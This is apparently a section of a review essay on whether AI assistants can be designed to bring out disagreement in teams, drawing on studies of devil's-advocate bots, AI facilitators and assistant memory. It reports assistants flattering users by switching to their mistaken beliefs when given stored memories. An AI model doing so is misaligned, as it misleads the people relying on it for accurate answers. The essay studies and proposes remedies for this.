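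Intelligence analysts have procedures that hospitals and airlines lack, including review by other agencies and written dissents. But these come after an author has chosen the evidence and become attached to a conclusion, and they are only as independent as the reviewers' sources. If reviewers use the same AI model as the author, they may miss the same gap.

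## Can AI be designed to bring out disagreement?

Instructions can make an assistant argue as well as agree, so one remedy for AI that weakens disagreement is AI that encourages it. Researchers have tried systems that argue against a group, speak for its most junior member or call on people who have said nothing. These systems have changed what people say in a discussion, and how they feel about it, more reliably than they have improved decisions.

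### An AI that argues against the group

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) recruited 350 people online and formed 120 groups of two or three. Each group judged whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI model's prediction, discussed the case and voted.

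The researchers trained the prediction model on data that left out Black defendants with few prior offenses. It was right 66 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent for those defendants. In most groups, a second AI, GPT-3.5, played devil's advocate. It argued against either the model's prediction or the majority's first opinion. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or replied throughout the discussion.

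Groups became significantly more accurate only when the devil's advocate argued against the model's prediction throughout the discussion. The gain was about 0.14 standard deviations on a scale adjusted for case difficulty (p = 0.047). There would be a roughly 18 percent chance of at least one difference that strong even if none of the four versions had any effect, so the result needs to be replicated. The gain came mainly from cases involving defendants like those in the training data. No version reliably stopped groups from following the model when it was wrong.

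Arguing against the majority had no significant effect, perhaps because people defend their own opinions harder than a machine's. If a team's assistants have all given the same wrong rule about blood thinners, a devil's advocate might do more good by challenging it as the software's answer, before team members come to think of it as their own.

The devil's advocate was also sometimes tiresome. It repeated itself and asked about facts that were not in the case files. "Let the devil dance by its own," one participant wrote. A current model would probably argue better than GPT-3.5. But in *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), a contrarian AI lowered students' psychological safety and their satisfaction with the teamwork, without making their work more creative. The students did not know it was an AI, and most of the challenges in their discussions came from it.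 *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates* (2025) reports that students with a contrarian AI sent a median of 11 messages each, compared with 10 in groups without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

An AI can therefore add objections to a discussion without getting the people in it to raise their own. This would not be enough in the invented case, because the most important objection depends on something only the nurse heard.

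### Speaking for the person who already disagrees

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways for an AI to help a junior member who disagrees with three seniors. The researchers randomly assigned 96 Korean participants to 24 groups of three "seniors" and one "junior." Each group spent 20 minutes choosing whom to promote and another 20 choosing a contractor. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one. Juniors believed their pay depended on the seniors' evaluation.

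Each group made two decisions, one without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI posted a gentle counterargument about once every eight messages, usually as a question. The other half had the same AI, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. Only the junior knew about this feature. Because the AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, the seniors could not tell which points came from the junior.

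| Juniors' average | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and reworded messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

(The first three rows use seven-point scales.)

With counterarguments alone, juniors were more satisfied and felt less marginalized, but they did not feel safer. One said the AI's arguing had made the atmosphere more fluid, and another was glad not to be the only person with a different opinion. With the private channel, juniors typed about 23 percent more than they did without AI, but this increase was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and they did not send more messages. They also felt less safe, less influential and less satisfied than they did without AI. The seniors'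 ratings barely changed.

The most likely reason is that seniors gave the AI's messages little weight. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. This harmed the junior only when the ignored message carried the junior's own point, which they could not defend as their own without giving up their anonymity. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, calls this invisibility. The junior also could not tell whether the seniors had rejected the idea itself or had dismissed it only because it seemed to come from the AI.

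The design had practical faults too. Juniors had to follow two conversations at once and wait for the AI's next turn, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One junior complained that the AI had made an idea sound too formal. Some seniors noticed that the AI changed its position as the group's opinion shifted, which made it seem to be disagreeing for the sake of it.

Rewording would do even more damage in the nurse's case. He is reporting what the patient told him, and the anesthetist needs to know who heard it so that she can ask exactly what the patient said. If an AI posted "Could he have taken a blood thinner recently?" the team wouldn't know that the patient had said anything about it or that the nurse had heard him. An assistant could avoid this by helping the nurse word his warning and leaving him to deliver it. One junior in the experiment similarly said they would keep using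 such a system for support but not as a substitute for voicing their own opinions.

Only 12 juniors tried each version of the AI, and final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80 percent of the time. Neither task had a right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the AI made decisions better or worse. An earlier paper, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), also reported that counterarguments raised satisfaction, in 12 groups with the same design. Some interview remarks in the two papers are nearly identical, so those groups are probably among the later paper's 24, and the earlier result does not add much confirmation.

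Lee and colleagues suggest letting juniors preview and edit their reworded messages and choose when they are sent. They also suggest making every member reply briefly to the AI's counterargument before a vote, so that nobody can ignore it. They have not tested either idea.

### Calling on people who have not spoken

An AI can facilitate a discussion without taking a position. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) studied 281 groups of five, each choosing a city to host a sporting event. The task was a hidden profile in which each member's facts, taken alone, favored the same wrong city. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds, often calling on quiet members by name, and kept track of the pros and cons. It had none of the facts about the cities. Other groups had an untrained human facilitator, a single reminder to share information or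 no help.

| | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| The facts mentioned favored the best city | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| The group chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help. They did not choose better, and the differences in the last row could easily be due to chance. In 63 percent of these groups, a simple count of the good and bad points mentioned favored the best city, yet only 23 percent chose it. Across all groups, facts about the city everyone initially favored were almost twice as strongly related to the final choice as facts about the best city.

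In the experiment by Córdova and colleagues, by contrast, members' facts pointed to different candidates, and AI facilitation raised the share of right answers. The comparison is loose because the two experiments also used different AI models and instructions, but it fits the earlier finding that groups rarely abandon a wrong answer that all their members start with. A facilitator may help a team use disagreement it already has but do little for one whose members already agree.

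Facilitation at least does not seem to make the experience worse for participants. People with the AI facilitator rated the task and their group about as highly as everyone else did, and in every condition between 77 and 80 percent would have repeated the task with the same group.

### Changing what the assistant remembers

A hospital could also leave the discussion alone and change the personal assistants or the rules for using them. Four such changes have different amounts of support:

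| Change | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Keep the user's profile out of questions that call for correction | A proposal, with tests of related changes to memory |
| Record each member's judgment before anyone consults an AI | Indirect evidence from experiments on AI advice |
| Show teammates what each member asked an assistant | A proposal, with indirect evidence from programmers |
| Give the team one shared assistant | Tested on groups of strangers |

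Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding a user's profile, or summarizing it differently, when a question calls for factual correction or disagreement. Software could identify such questions using a criterion from *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when models should ignore stored memories. The criterion is whether the answer should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. "Is one day without this drug long enough?" meets it, but "How should I put this to a surgeon who hates delays?" does not. The software would also have to screen old conversations, which raised inappropriate agreement by about two percentage points in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' test, even without a profile.

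Changing how an assistant stores memories has been better tested. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which users expressed mistaken beliefs, then asked models questions on which those beliefs could mislead them. On moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one about 6 percent of the time when it had the full conversation, and 41 percent of the time when it had only short memories extracted by Mem0, a commercial product. On science and medical questions, the rates were about 1 and 3.5 percent. Mem0 tended to keep the user's mistaken belief and drop the assistant's correction.

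Replacing these memories with a summary of what both sides had said cut the rate from 41 percent to 13 percent. The summaries took up about as much space as the memories, and the model did slightly better on a separate test of recall. Warning the model that memories might be mere opinions cut the rate only to 27 percent and slightly hurt recall. But the summaries had no way to reconcile old information with new, so they would probably work less well after a year of conversations.

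Deciding when to withhold memories may be harder than improving them. Bensal and colleagues trained small models to predict when stored memories would spoil a right answer, and most did poorly. Withholding memories can also leave a model's mistakes uncorrected. When a model had first answered a science question wrongly, memories of the user's correct beliefs led it to the right answer about 40 percent of the time. If the nurse had told his assistant about the tablet during admission, a filter would have to remove his admiration for the surgeon but keep what the patient said.

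### Writing down doubts before asking an AI

*Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026), a review of 113 papers on decisions made with language models, points to the order of steps as one of the choices that shape the result. If team members write down their judgments before anyone opens an assistant, they keep a record of doubts that an assistant might later talk them out of.

Chiang and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which procedures that made people think harder about an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. The experiment by Chiang and colleagues cannot show whether writing down an answer before seeing the AI's advice helps, because every group did this, including those without a devil's advocate. It does not always prevent overreliance, since the physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues also answered first and still abandoned 23 right answers after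 seeing the AI's advice.

The written record would help mainly if someone else reads it. In the invented figures for the trial proposed earlier, teams corrected about 45 percent of the errors. Suppose instead that members wrote down 90 percent of their doubts beforehand, someone read out every note, and teams still acted on 80 percent of what they heard. Teams would then correct 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percent, of the errors. That assumes a team takes a note as seriously as a spoken warning, which it may not.

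Writing down a verdict could also make people defend it. A form for recording observations and doubts would reduce that risk. The nurse could write "mentioned a tablet yesterday, not sure which drug" without taking a position on the operation. The form would still take a few minutes per case, and busy staff might fill it in as mechanically as they tick a checklist.

### Visible questions and a shared assistant

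If the surgeon's team could see that she had asked her assistant for reasons to go ahead, the anesthetist would know to ask about reasons to wait. The closest evidence comes from the programming students described earlier, who said they used AI more responsibly when a partner could see what they were doing. But this visibility could also discourage the nurse from asking his assistant about the surgeon. *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes a similar tension over whether an AI should address a dominating member publicly or in private. As a compromise, members could disclose only the questions behind material they bring to the meeting. The surgeon would have to show what she asked to get her summary of the research, while the nurse could keep his worries private until he was ready to voice them.

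A shared assistant makes everyone's questions visible to the team by default. In Córdova and colleagues' experiment, a shared assistant raised accuracy as much as private ones did, and people found it easier to use. But that assistant stepped in without being asked, so a shared chatbot that only answers questions might not help in the same way. A shared assistant can also expose the whole team to the same errors.

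### Will people listen to an AI that disagrees?

An AI instructed to object is giving assigned dissent, which was less effective than sincere dissent in Nemeth's experiments. People may discount it further because it comes from a machine, as seniors did in Lee and colleagues' study. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026) reports a similar penalty in bargaining over money, where players presented as AI in mixed groups earned about 18 percent less per round than players presented as human. The penalty also appeared when the other players believed the AI was acting for a person, and it was nearly twice as large when most of the group seemed to be human, which is also true of an operating room team. Bargaining differs from weighing a warning, but the result gives little reason to expect people to take a junior's view more seriously when an AI delivers it.

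Still, machine dissent has some effect on people. Tsuchiya and Baba found that people were much more likely to keep a correct answer when one of three AIs agreed with them. The juniors in Lee and colleagues' experiment also liked having an AI that argued with the seniors, even though the seniors mostly got their way. An AI may therefore be better at keeping a doubter from giving in than at persuading everyone else.

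An AI's objections would also deserve more attention if it objected selectively. If a plan has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the AI objects to half of flawed plans and a quarter of sound ones, its objection raises the estimate to 33 percent. Some challenges work even if nobody trusts the AI. For example, a person can check the answer to "When did he last take his blood thinner, and who confirmed it?"

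### Will people keep using it?

People often prefer an assistant that agrees with them, so they may stop using one that argues. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* proposes that moderate challenge improves decisions and makes people want to continue, while too much wears them out until they give up on the tool. Consistent with this hypothesis, one junior said that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to decide without AI and save the energy.

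A devil's advocate may improve a group's accuracy without the members feeling that it has. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, members of the most accurate groups rated their own performance lowest. They also rated their teammates' information 3.8 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 4.4 in groups without a devil's advocate.

A hospital can require staff to use a critical assistant, but it can't easily stop them from asking a friendlier chatbot the same question on their phones, so it would do better to make the criticism rare and specific. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* recommends limiting how often and how harshly an AI challenges people, and following each challenge with a prompt that helps the group bring its ideas together. The accuracy-first chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had instructions to point out problems in the user's reasoning and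 hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. An assistant with similar instructions could answer most of the nurse's questions without arguing. When he asked whether the surgeon would already have dealt with the blood thinner, it could reply that she can't have checked a tablet that only he has heard about.
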